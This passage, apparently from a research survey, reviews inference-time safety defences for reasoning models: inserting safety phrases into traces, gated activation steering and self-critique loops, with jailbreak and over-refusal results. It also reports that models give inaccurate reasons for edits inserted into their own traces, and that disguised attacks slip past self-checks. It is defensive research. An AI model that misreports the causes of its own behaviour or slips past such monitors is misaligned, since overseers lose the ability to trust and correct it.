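If a harmful output is 20 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the system should refuse when the probability of a harmful output is above about 4.8%. If running a second check is a twentieth as bad as a wrongful refusal, the check is worth running when that probability is above about 0.25%. Mild interventions, such as adding a reminder to the reasoning trace, can also justify a low threshold if they do little damage to responses to harmless requests and do change the harmful responses.

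## Redirecting the reasoning by inserting text

A system can redirect a model by adding a sentence to its reasoning trace and letting the model continue. In published tests, a few words about safety often cut harmful outputs by half or more. A monitor that decides when to add them may not be necessary, because adding the same kind of sentence to every trace can also have a large effect.

### Why inserted words change what follows

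A language model continues from whatever text is in its trace, whether or not it generated that text. Let *c* be the request and the trace so far. The model normally samples its next step from the distribution π(· | *c*). After a system inserts a phrase *s*, the model samples from π(· | *c*, *s*) instead.

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, measured how strong this effect is. They wrote 50 questions for which models nearly always include one particular item in the answer, such as Einstein in a list of the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They then started the trace with a sentence telling the model to leave that item out, giving either an absurd reason, such as hatred of humans, or a plausible one, such as propagandists having misused Einstein's name. The table shows how often the item still appeared, with 5,000 answers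 per model in each column.

| Model | Nothing inserted | Absurd reason | Plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% |

The questions were the same in every column, so the inserted sentence caused the drop. But this is easier than making a model refuse, because the sentence named exactly what to change and the user didn't care whether Einstein appeared. A safety reminder is less specific, and it conflicts with the user's request.

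In a case study, the model's reasoning described the omission as something the user wanted when the sentence was in the user's prompt, but as the model's own decision ("I should avoid Lincoln") when the same sentence was inserted in the trace. When Hao and colleagues asked the models why they had left the item out, their answers gave the absurd reason only 1% to 18% of the time, depending on the model, and the plausible one 14% to 71% of the time. Asking a model why it refused is therefore a poor way to find out whether an inserted reminder caused the refusal.

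### The same sentence in every trace

*Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* tested inserting text without a monitor. In its main safety experiments, every trace began with a statement that the model is a helpful, respectful and honest assistant. One test set was XSTest, which has 200 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones that sound dangerous.

Without the sentence, three models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs refused fewer than 20% of the harmful requests. Adding it raised the refusal rate by about 40 percentage points. Full compliance with the harmless requests fell by less than two points in the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, and by more in the 7-billion-parameter model. On SORRY-Bench, the refusal rate rose by up to 26.9 points, but all 450 requests in that benchmark are harmful, so it doesn't measure over-refusal.

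The gains were much smaller in models that already refused more. QwQ-32B gained about 10 points on XSTest. STAR1-32B, a version of the 32-billion-parameter model with extra safety training, gained 3 to 5 points on XSTest and less than 2 on SORRY-Bench. A large fall in harmful outputs may therefore depend as much on how weak the original model's refusals were as on the intervention.

The wording and position of the inserted sentence both affect how often the model refuses. A longer sentence, with an instruction to check how dangerous the request was, raised refusals of harmful requests by roughly another 10 points, but it also cut compliance with harmless ones by more than 10 points. In a version of the test that also put a reminder in the prompt, the model refused about 70% of harmful requests when the sentence opened the trace and about 50% when it came later. The model complied with about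 96% of harmless requests with the sentence at the start and about 98% with it later.

The researchers suggest that a model is less able to change course once it has reasoned for a while. They also found that, during reasoning, the model attended mostly to its own trace and much less to the prompt, which would explain why a reminder works better in the trace. This explanation is fairly tentative because the published attention maps come from a single example.

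They also tried a more adaptive method, in which a second model read the trace and rewrote it to be safer. The fixed sentence did better under most prompts, and on SORRY-Bench the two methods were within three points of each other. The second model was small (7 billion parameters), and a more capable one might have beaten the fixed sentence, but in this test, tailoring the edit to the trace brought little benefit.

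### How SafeThink decides when to insert

SafeThink, the defence by Ghosal and colleagues from the first section, adds its phrase only when a guard model objects. Its safety score runs from −1 to 1, with higher values safer, so it is a risk score turned upside down. The system works like this:

1. The model proposes the next step of its reasoning.
2. Llama Guard 3 scores the trace with that step included.
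3. If the score is at least 0, the system keeps the step and goes back to 1.
4. If the score is below 0, the system discards the step, inserts "Wait, think safely" and has the model generate replacements (three in the main tests).
5. The reasoning continues, with the same check on each new step.

Ghosal and colleagues present the choice of phrase as a constrained optimisation problem. The phrase should change the model's behaviour as little as possible while making a safe next step likely enough:

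choose *s* to minimise D(π(· | *c*, *s*) ‖ π(· | *c*))

subject to P(score of next step ≥ τ | *c*, *s*) ≥ ρ

τ is the threshold, and ρ is the required probability of a safe step. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if the phrase leaves the probabilities of all next steps unchanged and grows as the phrase changes them more.

The change must be large when the model is about to do something harmful. Raising the chance of a safe next step from 1% to 80% requires a divergence of at least 3.2 (with natural logarithms), whatever the phrase, while raising it from 90% to 95% requires only about 0.02. The builder wants a large change on harmful requests, so the divergence matters more on harmless ones. But Ghosal and colleagues measured it on jailbreak prompts, so the objective doesn't limit over-refusal, and only the threshold protects harmless requests.

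In practice, the system doesn't solve this problem while it runs. GPT-4 read some unsafe traces and suggested short corrective phrases, and the researchers picked one to use throughout. "Wait, think again" failed to bring the reasoning above the threshold, while phrases that mentioned safety succeeded. (The written selection rule compares the probability of a safe step with τ where it seems to mean ρ. With τ at 0, every phrase would pass.)

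### What SafeThink achieved

Ghosal and colleagues tested six open reasoning models that handle images, on four benchmarks. JailbreakV-28K pairs jailbreak text with various images, and the other three (Hades, FigStep and MM-SafetyBench) put harmful material in the image itself. The attack success rate fell from 63.33% to 5.74% for LlamaV-o1 on JailbreakV-28K, from 69.07% to 5.65% for R1-Onevision on Hades, and from 59.64% to 2.84% for Vision-R1 on MM-SafetyBench. One of the weaker results was for LlamaV-o1 on FigStep, where the rate fell from 60.2% to 17.2%.

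The next table compares methods on JailbreakV-28K and on MathVista, a set of mathematics questions about images. The figures are averages across models.

| Method | Attack success rate | MathVista accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 44.01% | 63.51% |
| Empty trace (ZeroThink) | 31.09% | 54.41% |
| Very short trace (LessThink) | 31.78% | 52.98% |
| Trace opens with "Let's think about safety first" | 31.75% | 60.86% |
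| SafeThink | 5.30% | 63.46% |

The two methods that cut the reasoning short come from *SafeChain* (2025), which found that an empty trace was the most effective of its methods that required no training on DeepSeek-R1 models. In this comparison, the empty trace was much less effective and lowered accuracy by about nine points. SafeThink had almost no effect on accuracy, which went from 65.20% to 65.00% for R1-Onevision.

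Counting harmful traces as well as harmful answers probably makes SafeThink look more effective than it is, because SafeThink deletes steps that its guard flags as unsafe. Some of the drop could therefore come from removing harmful text from the trace without changing the answer. The other methods in the table delete nothing, so they can't benefit in this way. Counting harmful answers separately would show how large this effect is.

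The intervention appears to add little time. On 100 JailbreakV-28K prompts, average response time across five of the models rose from about 7.6 to 7.9 seconds. But a successful intervention on a harmful prompt often saves time by ending in a short refusal. A harmless request with a long trace would need a guard check at every step without that saving.

### Early steps and extra samples

Ghosal and colleagues tested how long the system needs to monitor reasoning by letting it intervene only in the first *m* steps, using three combinations of model and benchmark. The attack success rate dropped steeply as *m* rose, and most of the reduction came by *m* = 3, often by *m* = 2. This fits the finding that Thinking Intervention works best at the start of a trace.

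This is also a reason to doubt that the monitor contributes much. If checking the first three steps is nearly always enough, later checks add little on these prompts. And if most jailbreak prompts trigger the guard in the first step or two, it may mainly be detecting a dangerous request, which it could do before the reasoning starts. The share of prompts that triggered an insertion at each step would help test this.

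In another experiment, the researchers tested whether the phrase was necessary or the model only needed more attempts. At points partway through the trace, they sampled up to 20 possible next steps without the phrase and kept the one with the highest safety score, a method called best-of-*N* sampling. On Hades, even the best of 20 stayed below the threshold for all three models tested, while two samples with the phrase were enough to cross it.

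This is good evidence that the phrase does something that extra sampling doesn't. However, the outcome was the guard's own score, which is the problem of using one classifier as both monitor and judge. (The attack success rates come from a different judge, GPT-4.)

Ghosal and colleagues conclude that safe next steps have a probability near zero without the phrase, which is hard to reconcile with their main results. VLAA-Thinker, one of the three models, had an attack success rate of 28.67% on Hades with no defence. Under the any-of-three rule, all three of its responses were safe on the other 71% of prompts, so safe steps can't have been rare there. The best-of-*N* result may apply only to the harder prompts, or the guard may give low scores to reasoning that discusses a harmful request before refusing it.

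### Whether the phrase needs a monitor

The paper and its appendix don't compare SafeThink with inserting "Wait, think safely" into every trace without a monitor. The closest comparison is with the fixed opening about safety from *SAFEPATH* (2025). SafeThink's attack success rate was 26 points lower, but besides using a monitor, SafeThink uses a different phrase, places it after the reasoning has begun, can repeat it, discards unsafe steps and generates several replacements. Any of these differences could account for part of the gap. AdaShield, which adds a warning to every prompt, did slightly better than the fixed opening, with an attack success rate of about 28%, but it differs from SafeThink in most of the same ways.

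The phrase also had an advantage over the fixed opening, because Ghosal and colleagues chose it using 500 samples from the same four benchmarks that they used for the final tests. They describe the samples as held out, and picking one short phrase from a list is unlikely to overfit to individual prompts. The more serious problem is that the phrase suits the kinds of attack in these benchmarks and could do worse on others. Choosing it on three benchmarks and testing it on the fourth would have been fairer.

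The appendix gives a partial answer. Raising the threshold makes the system insert the phrase more often, so it comes closer to inserting it every time. When Ghosal and colleagues raised the threshold from 0 to 0.3, safety barely improved, but MathVista accuracy fell from 65.0% to 61.4% for R1-Onevision and from 64.7% to 60.5% for LlamaV-o1. This suggests that the monitor helps mainly by not inserting the phrase on harmless requests. Replacing Llama Guard 3 with Qwen3Guard also made little difference to the attack success rate, as one would expect if the phrase accounts for most of the safety gain, though both guards could also just be good monitors.

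One trigger that doesn't use a risk score comes from Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* Their system, SafeRemind, checks the model's next-token probabilities at the end of each line of reasoning and calculates their entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

Low entropy means that the model is fairly certain what comes next. When the entropy *H* is below a threshold, SafeRemind inserts a reminder, such as a question about whether the request violates safety policies, up to a fixed number of times. Llama Guard 3 classified 90.5% of DeepSeek-R1 7B's responses on HarmBench as safe with this method, up from 45.0% without it.

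Kim and colleagues report that SafeRemind also preserved the models' core reasoning ability. Low entropy isn't a sign of danger, since entropy can be just as low when a model writes a recipe as when it writes something harmful.

If a trigger like this is enough to protect harmless requests from refusal, then low over-refusal is weak evidence that a monitor's risk score is accurate. Over-refusal might be low just because the method inserts the reminder less often or at a better moment.

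Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningGuard*, give some evidence that it matters when the text is inserted. They add a phrase to every trace, asking whether the model should be answering at all, and vary only its position. They prefer to insert it just after the token that receives the most attention from later tokens, which tends to mark the point where the model stops restating the user's question and starts working on it.

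On an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, putting the phrase at the start gave an F1 on XSTest of at most 0.56, because the model refused so many harmless requests. Putting it after the first sentence, or at the point chosen by attention, gave at least 0.81. With the first-sentence rule, the model complied with up to 45% of harmful requests on SORRY-Bench, compared with at most 16% with the attention rule. Wang and colleagues therefore got most of the benefit of selective insertion without deciding which requests were risky. The poor results of a fixed opening in some studies may be partly due to its position.

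These results look inconsistent with Thinking Intervention, where adding a sentence at the start of every trace reduced compliance by less than two points in larger models. The wording probably explains much of the difference, since telling a model that it is helpful and honest is milder than asking whether it should answer. *SAFEPATH* found that openings containing a refusal or a warning of harm made a model skip its reasoning even on an ordinary mathematics question, whereas the model solved the question after SAFEPATH's own milder opening. Smaller models also seem to have more trouble distinguishing the two kinds of request.

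The best argument that a monitor reduces harm as well as over-refusal is that it can try again. In one of Ghosal and colleagues' examples, the model carried on with a harmful request after the first "Wait, think safely" and refused only after the second. A single phrase at the start would have failed there. To show that this happens often, they would need to compare SafeThink with a version that inserts the phrase after each of the first three steps on every request. (A later section makes the general case for such comparisons.)

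The evaluation would also need to measure over-refusal, meaning how often the system refuses harmless requests. Its only test on harmless requests is MathVista, and mathematics questions rarely seem dangerous enough to trigger a guard model. A system that refused one in ten harmless questions about medicines or computer security could still score 65% on MathVista.

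## Redirecting the reasoning by editing activations

Activation steering changes what a model writes by adding a vector to its activations. In *REACT*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that steering once, at the third token of the reasoning trace, raised the share of fully safe outputs from 29% to 82%. Almost all of the improvement came from the change this made to a single word, so inserting text might have worked nearly as well.

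### How REACT builds and applies its edit

The vector has to point from unsafe reasoning towards safe reasoning. To find it, Zhang and colleagues took 170 harmful prompts, each with one safe and one unsafe response. Both responses in a pair follow the same prompt, so the topic can't explain the difference between them. They ran every response through the model they wanted to protect and recorded its activations, *h*, in one layer at the third token of the trace. The starting direction is the difference between two averages:

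δ = (average *h* in safe traces) − (average *h* in unsafe traces)

With only two activations, averages of (3, 1) for safe traces and (1, 2) for unsafe ones would give δ = (2, −1).

In 123 of the 170 pairs, both traces begin with the same three tokens. A model's activations at a token depend only on the text up to that point, so these pairs contribute nothing to the starting direction, which comes entirely from the other 47.

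The next step refines δ on 32 of the pairs. Let *N* be the average of −log *p* over the rest of the trace, where *p* is the probability that the edited model assigns to each token. *N* is low when the model is likely to write that trace. Training minimises:

loss for a safe trace = *N* + λ‖δ‖²/*d*

loss for an unsafe trace = −*N* + λ‖δ‖²/*d*

This makes safe traces more likely and unsafe ones less likely. The last term, in which *d* is the number of activations in the layer, keeps the edit small. Refining the direction helps a lot when the edit is weak. At half the usual strength, a refined direction made 79.6% of outputs fully safe, compared with 36.1% for the simple difference in averages. At full strength, which the main test used, the simple difference did about as well (80.8% compared with 78.5%).

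The gate is a linear classifier that reads the activations before the edit. Zhang and colleagues trained it on 720 requests, half of them harmful, and chose a threshold at which it triggered on at most 5% of 90 other harmless requests. If *g* is 1 when the gate triggers and 0 when it doesn't, and α is the strength of the edit, then:

edited *h* = *h* + *g* × α × δ

The system makes this edit once. The model then writes the rest of the trace and the answer as usual.

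### Six versions of one model

The main test used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. It included the 273 harmful prompts in StrongREJECT-273, which come from a different source than the training pairs, and another 450 based on SORRY-Bench, which come from the same source as the pairs. Each version of the model responded to every prompt three times. An output is fully safe only if Llama Guard 3 classifies both the reasoning trace and the answer as safe.

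| Version | Fully safe, StrongREJECT-273 | Fully safe, SORRY-Bench prompts | Harmless requests refused | Harmless requests that triggered the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 29.06% | 47.48% | 5.33% | no gate |
| AlphaSteer | 31.87% | 47.63% | 5.60% | no gate |
| CAST | 65.08% | 70.00% | 5.47% | 1.20% |
| Edit at the prompt boundary | 71.31% | 69.85% | 5.47% | 0.80% |
| REACT without its gate | 82.05% | 75.11% | 10.67% | no gate |
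| REACT | 82.05% | 74.96% | 5.40% | 4.67% |

*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) introduces CAST, which adds a refusal vector to the model's activations when a gate triggers. The gate compares the activations with a condition vector learned by contrasting safe and unsafe prompts (*PatchBench*, 2026). *AlphaSteer* (2025) uses a matrix instead of an on-off gate. The matrix calculates the added vector from the activations and is designed to give almost zero for harmless requests.

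Zhang and colleagues adapted both methods to their own model and data, so these scores may not reflect how well the originals work. AlphaSteer's score is particularly weak evidence because the strength used, 0.2, may have been too low to have much effect. It was chosen under a rule that allowed very little damage to harmless responses.

The prompt-boundary version edits the last token before the reasoning starts, so comparing it with REACT should show the benefit of waiting for a few tokens of reasoning. The 10.7-point gap between them is uncertain, though. REACT's score had a standard deviation of four points across the three runs. In a separate single run, the prompt-boundary edit scored 74.4% and REACT 76.9%, with a 95% interval for the difference from four points in favour of the prompt-boundary edit to nine in favour of REACT. The prompt-boundary edit's score also depends on where training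 starts. Without a gate, it scored 59.3% when training started from the difference in averages and 78.0% from zero.

### What the gate adds

REACT was also tested without its gate, so that it applied the same edit to every request. The tests of SafeThink lacked this kind of comparison. On StrongREJECT-273, the gate triggered on every prompt, so the outputs were identical with and without it and the gate did not improve safety.

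The gate's benefit was on harmless requests. Editing every response doubled the refusal rate from 5.33% to 10.67% and cut the average usefulness score from 92.0 to 87.4 out of 100. With the gate, the rate was 5.40% and the score was 91.9. The gate mistakenly triggered on 70 of 1,500 harmless responses, but the total number of refusals rose by only one.

The gate seems to work about as well without reading the reasoning. In a single run, Zhang and colleagues kept the same edit but had the gate read activations at the end of the prompt. With this change, 78.8% of outputs were fully safe, compared with 79.1% for the usual gate, and the gate triggered on 0.8% of harmless requests instead of 4.6%. In practice the gate screens prompts, so REACT's results support editing activations but provide little evidence about whether monitoring the reasoning helps.

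A gate can also fail on harmless requests unlike those in its training data. *AlphaSteer* found that CAST's gate treated mathematics problems as harmful, and every model tested with CAST scored 0% on two standard sets of problems. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) found that CAST's gate often failed to trigger with Gemma 2 2B, so even a stronger edit did little to reduce toxic text. REACT's harmless test set contains 500 everyday instructions with a median length of nine words. It doesn't measure mathematics or coding ability, so it could miss a failure like CAST's on mathematics problems.

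### Why early edits work best

To study timing, Zhang and colleagues trained a separate direction for each of the first five tokens. They then applied the third token's direction, at the same strength, to each of the first nine tokens. The table shows the percentage-point increase in fully safe outputs on StrongREJECT-273.

| Token edited | Most common token there | Direction trained at that token | Direction trained at the third token |
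|---|---|---|---|
| First | Okay | +6.4 | +7.8 |
| Second | comma | +40.9 | +55.2 |
| Third | so | +49.7 | +49.5 |
| Fourth | I | 0.0 | +45.4 |
| Fifth | 'm | −1.8 | +27.5 |
| Sixth | | not tested | +39.0 |
| Seventh | | not tested | +8.3 |
| Eighth | | not tested | +10.9 |
| Ninth | | not tested | +12.2 |

Editing at the fourth token worked well with the third token's direction, though the fourth token's own direction seemed useless. Training at the fourth token was unreliable, with three more attempts giving gains of 28.6, −0.5 and 6.4 points. The last column is therefore a better guide to when to intervene. Edits worked well from the second token to the sixth, and much less well afterwards.

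This model nearly always begins its trace with "Okay, so I". In 256 of 272 cases, editing the activations at "so" changed the next token, each time from "I" to "the". An edit can influence the rest of the response through that changed token, or through the altered activations that it leaves behind, which the model draws on when it writes later tokens. Zhang and colleagues separated the two:

| Version | Gain on StrongREJECT-273 | Gain on SORRY-Bench prompts |
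|---|---|---|
| Full edit | +50.7 | +27.3 |
| Changed next token, activations unedited | +49.6 | +26.8 |
| Edited activations, original next token | −0.2 | +0.7 |

The changed token alone produced about 98% of the gain. The peak probably comes early because the first few words determine whether the model starts working on the request or assessing it. Once it has started on the request, changing a word makes less difference. When Zhang and colleagues forced the trace to begin with neutral words such as "First,", the best place to edit moved to the fourth token after them. The best place therefore seems to depend on how the model opens its own reasoning rather than on a fixed position.

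Even without any edit, opening the trace with the neutral words "First, let me think." raised the share of fully safe outputs from 28.2% to 78.3%, which is close to what REACT achieves in most runs. Adding the edit raised it to 85.8%. The phrase doesn't mention safety, so much of REACT's benefit may come from breaking this model's habit of starting with "Okay, so I". The tests of these phrases used only harmful prompts, so their effect on harmless requests is unknown.

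*First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also found that adding text to the reasoning trace can work as well as editing activations. On the same 8-billion-parameter model, starting the trace with a single safety-related token cut the attack success rate on StrongREJECT from 37.38% to 4.47%, while adding a refusal direction to the activations at the first token cut it to 7.35%.

They trace the problem to a sharp drop in refusal-related activations at the first generated token, when the reasoning begins. Before that, while reading a harmful prompt, a reasoning model resembles an ordinary chat model from the same family. They also trained an artificial token to prevent the drop. Placing it right before the reasoning cut the attack success rate to 2.2%. A version trained for the start of the prompt left the rate at 41.9%, which is further evidence that position matters.

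Inserting text repeatedly may work even better. Zhang and colleagues adapted SafeThink to their model and found that 88.0% of its outputs on StrongREJECT-273 were fully safe, compared with 79.9% for REACT. The comparison favors SafeThink because Llama Guard 3 was both its monitor and the judge. SafeThink refused just under 6% of harmless requests, about the same as REACT, which partly fills a gap in its original tests. But it called the guard model 15,810 times over 3,669 requests, or about four times per request, whereas REACT needs no second model.

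### Predicting risk and changing it

If edits worked best where probes predict harm best, a builder could choose where to intervene by comparing probes. On StrongREJECT, the AUROC of Zhang and colleagues' probes rose from 64.8 at the end of the prompt to 71.4 at the third token and 75.0 at the fifth. Between the third and fifth tokens, the gain from an edit fell from 49.5 points to 27.5. (On the SORRY-Bench prompts, prediction didn't improve between those tokens.)

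A probe benefits from seeing more of the trace because it has more evidence about what the model will do. For much the same reason, a later edit has less chance of changing the outcome, so it is best to edit before the reasoning has settled on one.

A system could try to get both advantages by predicting risk at a later token and then going back to edit an earlier one. Zhang and colleagues tested this in a single run, predicting risk at the fifth token and editing the third. With this version, 73.6% of outputs were fully safe, compared with 76.9% for ordinary REACT, and it triggered on nearly twice as many harmless requests.

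### How far REACT's results reach

Only one guard model, Llama Guard, labelled outputs for safety in the main test, but other checks support a large improvement. One person labelled 100 pairs of outputs from each set of harmful prompts. On StrongREJECT-273, the share judged safe rose from 33% without REACT to 87% with it, close to Llama Guard's figures. On the SORRY-Bench prompts, it rose from 41% to 63%. Llama Guard labelled 75% of the outputs with REACT safe on those prompts, so it may have missed some harmful ones, although 100 is a small sample. Scores from GPT-4o mini, using the benchmarks' own grading instructions, also improved on both sets.

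It is less clear how much safer the answers became. Yang and colleagues used the same model, the same guard and nearly the same prompts, but found harm in only 37% of the unedited model's responses. In REACT's test, about 71% of outputs were not fully safe, probably in large part because the test also counted harmful traces. If so, part of REACT's 53-point gain comes from cleaner traces rather than safer answers.

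The results also vary by model. The edit raised the share of fully safe outputs from 20.2% to 58.9% in a 7-billion-parameter model, and from 9.9% to 27.7% in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. In a single gated run of the smaller model, most of the gain came from a drop in malformed outputs, such as those without a finished trace and answer, which count as neither safe nor unsafe. Fully safe outputs increased by 19 percentage points, while unsafe ones fell by less than seven.

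All three models were trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The edit did much less for Qwen3-8B, which was not trained on them and was already fully safe about 80% of the time. Editing the third token added 2.2 points on StrongREJECT-273, but the unedited model's score varied from 76.6% to 81.7% across the five comparisons in that test, so the gain could easily be chance.

REACT was tested on ordinary harmless requests, and early interventions can do more damage on requests that only sound dangerous. On XSTest, Yang and colleagues found that a fixed safety phrase at the start of the trace raised the 8-billion-parameter model's over-refusal rate from 5.2% to 22.4%, while their trained token raised it to 11.6%. REACT's gate might avoid these extra refusals, but only if it can distinguish requests that merely sound dangerous from harmful ones.

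### Other ways to use activations for steering

*SafeCompass* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses activations to decide when to insert text into the reasoning. At several points in the trace, the system calculates how adding some safety-related words would change the activations, then subtracts the effect of adding the same number of neutral tokens. The result is a safety direction for that point. If the current activations don't match this direction closely enough, the system inserts a sentence telling the model to consider the ethics of the task.

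SafeCompass intervened in 18.54% of cases and had the lowest attack success rate of the defences in its tests. At best, it reduced successful attacks by a factor of ten, according to its conference summary. Inserting the sentence when the safety score was above the threshold brought no significant improvement. This suggests that the score identifies useful moments to intervene, although reasoning that is already safe also has less room for improvement.

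Li and colleagues, whose edits made one model's traces look much safer than its answers, use a separate direction for each of their 20 safety principles. For principle *k*, *vₖ* points from the average activations of unsafe examples to those of safe examples, and has a length of 1. The gate for that principle opens when:

(distance from *h* to the safe average) − (distance from *h* to the unsafe average) > margin

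The system then adds every direction whose gate is open:

edited *h* = *h* + α × Σ *vₖ*

It does this once, before the model starts writing, so this method doesn't monitor the reasoning either. The best trade-off was on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, where unsafe traces fell from 354 to 197 and unsafe answers from 360 to 203 on 2,000 prompts. The model kept 97.7% of its average accuracy on three tests of general ability.

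Here the gate seems to matter for safety as well as for harmless requests. In their 20-prompt test, the usual gated method reduced unsafe outputs by nine for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and by eight for the 7-billion-parameter one. With all 20 directions always on, the reductions were one and five. The always-on version may do worse because adding 20 vectors makes the edit too large. Li and colleagues found that increasing α from 2.0 to 2.5 also lost part of the benefit. A fairer test would keep the total size of the edit the same. Their main comparisons, with the unedited model and variants of their own method, don't show whether 20 directions work better than one.

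Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, borrow a method that engineers use to find the states from which a vehicle or aircraft can't avoid failure. They define a safety margin, ℓ, as 0.5 minus the probability that a classifier gives to the text so far being offensive. The value of the activations *zₜ* at token *t* is the lowest margin that the response will reach from there to its last token, *T*:

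*V*(*zₜ*) = min(ℓ(*zₜ*), ℓ(*zₜ₊₁*), …, ℓ(*z_T*))

If *V* is zero or lower, the text is offensive or will become so. *V* depends on text that hasn't been generated yet, so a small neural network is trained to predict it from the current activations. When the prediction falls to a threshold, the system tests random edits to the activations, up to a fixed size, and applies the one with the highest predicted value. It can do this at every token, whereas REACT edits only once.

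The table shows how often steering led to an inoffensive response on prompts that led to offensive responses without steering. RE-Control also learns a value function, while SAP moves activations into a region that it has learned to treat as safe.

| Model | SAP | RE-Control | Latent reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 11.7% | 33.4% | 84.8% |
| Llama2-7b | 19.0% | 48.4% | 73.1% |
| Ministral-8B | 21.6% | 38.0% | 69.4% |
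| Falcon-7B | 29.9% | 16.9% | 54.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 40.3% | 40.4% | 67.4% |

These results cover only offensive language, and the classifier used to train the value function also scored the outputs. Some of the improvement comes from text that makes little sense, such as a question about how you would feel "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm". On Llama2-7b, the monitor that triggers the edits identified 98% of offensive responses but also flagged about 25% of inoffensive ones.

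Every response in the table was offensive before steering, so any change could only improve the score. Comparing against random edits of the same size, chosen without the value function, would show how much of the improvement comes from predicting the risk.

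## Self-critique and outside checks within a fixed budget

A system can use extra computation to check what the model has written, instead of inserting text or editing activations. In one test, having a model check its own text cut the attack success rate from 77.5% to 5.9%, and a single early check produced most of the drop. But a model's own checks miss whatever it doesn't recognise as harmful. Checkers that follow fixed rules are more reliable, but they only exist for narrow tasks.

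### How a critique loop works and what it costs

A basic critique loop has four steps:

1. The model writes a draft.
2. The same model, or an outside checker, assesses it.
3. If the draft passes, the system returns it.
4. If it fails, the model revises it and the system goes back to step 2, until the rounds run out.

*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, traces this loop to two earlier methods. Constitutional AI had models assess outputs against written principles, and Self-Refine turned criticism and revision into a general procedure. (A later section covers Anthropic's self-assessment after a response.)

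If each draft takes *d* tokens, each critique takes *c* tokens, and the draft passes on check number *k*, the total is:

tokens written = *k* × (*d* + *c*)

With 1,000-token drafts and 300-token critiques, a response that passes the first check uses 1,300 tokens, and one that passes on the third uses 3,900. The user has to wait for all of these tokens to be generated, because showing a draft before it passes would defeat the purpose of the check.

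Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Inference-Time Self-Reflection and Cost-Bounded Early Stopping*, tested a self-critique loop that stops when the critique returns "CONFIRMED" or the model reaches a set number of generations. The loop stopped early on 82% to 88% of questions and averaged about 2.1 generations. A draft and one check take two generations, so even a loop that rarely revises doubles the number of model calls compared with answering once.

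They also tried ending the loop when the model's stated confidence reached a threshold. This didn't work because the model was overconfident, and the loop stopped at the first draft for every threshold from 0.6 up.

If the rounds run out, their system returns the latest revision, even though it hasn't passed a check. That is reasonable for the reasoning and mathematics questions they tested, but a safety system should instead refuse or pass the case to a stronger check.

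Extra rounds of correction can add delay without improving safety. *AgentVisor* (2026), a defence for AI agents against instructions hidden in outside text, took 1.45 times as long with two rounds as with one, and 1.90 times as long with three. The attack success rate was 1.73% in all three cases.

### Progressive Self-Reflection

Phan, Li and Lei (2025), in *Think Twice, Generate Once*, check the text while the model is still writing it. Their method, Progressive Self-Reflection, pauses every 32 tokens and adds a sentence that begins "Let me check if the generated text is harmless or harmful". It then compares the probabilities that the model gives to "harmful" and "harmless" as the next word. This amounts to using a threshold of 0.5 on the following risk score:

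risk score = P(harmful) / (P(harmful) + P(harmless))

If the score is above the threshold, the system rewinds to the last point that passed a check and either generates new text from there or gives a safe reply. Otherwise, it removes the added sentence and lets the model continue. The model acts as its own guard model, so the system doesn't need memory for a separate one.

The tests used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable token. Rewinding alone would therefore reproduce the same text, so something else must have made the new output safe. If that output was usually a standard refusal, the method is closer to stopping the model than to helping it correct itself.

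The table shows attack success rates on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests, by the number of checks allowed.

| Model | None | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.47% | 11.11% | 9.85% | 7.27% | 6.57% | 5.86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 89.39% | 14.04% | 10.10% | 6.87% | 5.56% | 5.45% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 44.44% | 6.77% | 5.15% | 4.34% | 3.84% | 3.23% |

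The paper's headline results are falls from 77.5% to 5.9%, from 89.7% to 5.6% and from 44.4% to 3.8%. The first uses unlimited checks and the other two use eight. (The paper's summary gives 89.7% as the base model's starting rate, but its results table gives 89.39%.)

The first check accounts for 90% to 93% of the total drop in each model. Going from four checks to eight lowers the rate by at most a third of a percentage point per added check. This fits the earlier findings that inserted text and activation edits work best near the start of a response. Most of the benefit therefore came from reading 32 tokens, when the check may have relied mainly on the request itself.

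Phan and colleagues also compared their method with separate guard models. On HEx-PHI, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct had an attack success rate of 34.85% without a defence, 9.39% with the guard model NemoGuard, 9.09% with one self-check and 7.88% with unlimited self-checks. In the paper's table, which covers six sets of harmful prompts, NemoGuard had the lower rate on three, unlimited self-checks had the lower rate on two, and they tied on one. The paper's text instead gives NemoGuard two wins and three losses. A self-check therefore seems about as good as a strong guard model on these prompts, while using less memory.

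The method works much less well when an attack disguises a harmful request. On a set of prompts that present harmful requests as language games, one check reduced Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's rate only from 88.62% to 85.20%, and unlimited checks left it at 46.22%. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the rate was still 84.79% with unlimited checks. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the method can catch only what the model recognises as harmful.

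The effect on ordinary tasks was small. With unlimited checks, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score rose from 79.82% to 80.69% on school mathematics and from 60.80% to 61.19% on general exam questions, and its summaries were about as good as before. But these tasks, like SafeThink's test on MathVista, provide little evidence about over-refusal.

None of the tested models is a reasoning model, and replies in the jailbreak tests were limited to 512 tokens, which allows at most 16 checks. A 16,700-token trace, like those in the first section, would need over 500 checks at the same spacing. That would make the method far slower and create many more chances for a false alarm.

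### Predicting how many checks a request needs

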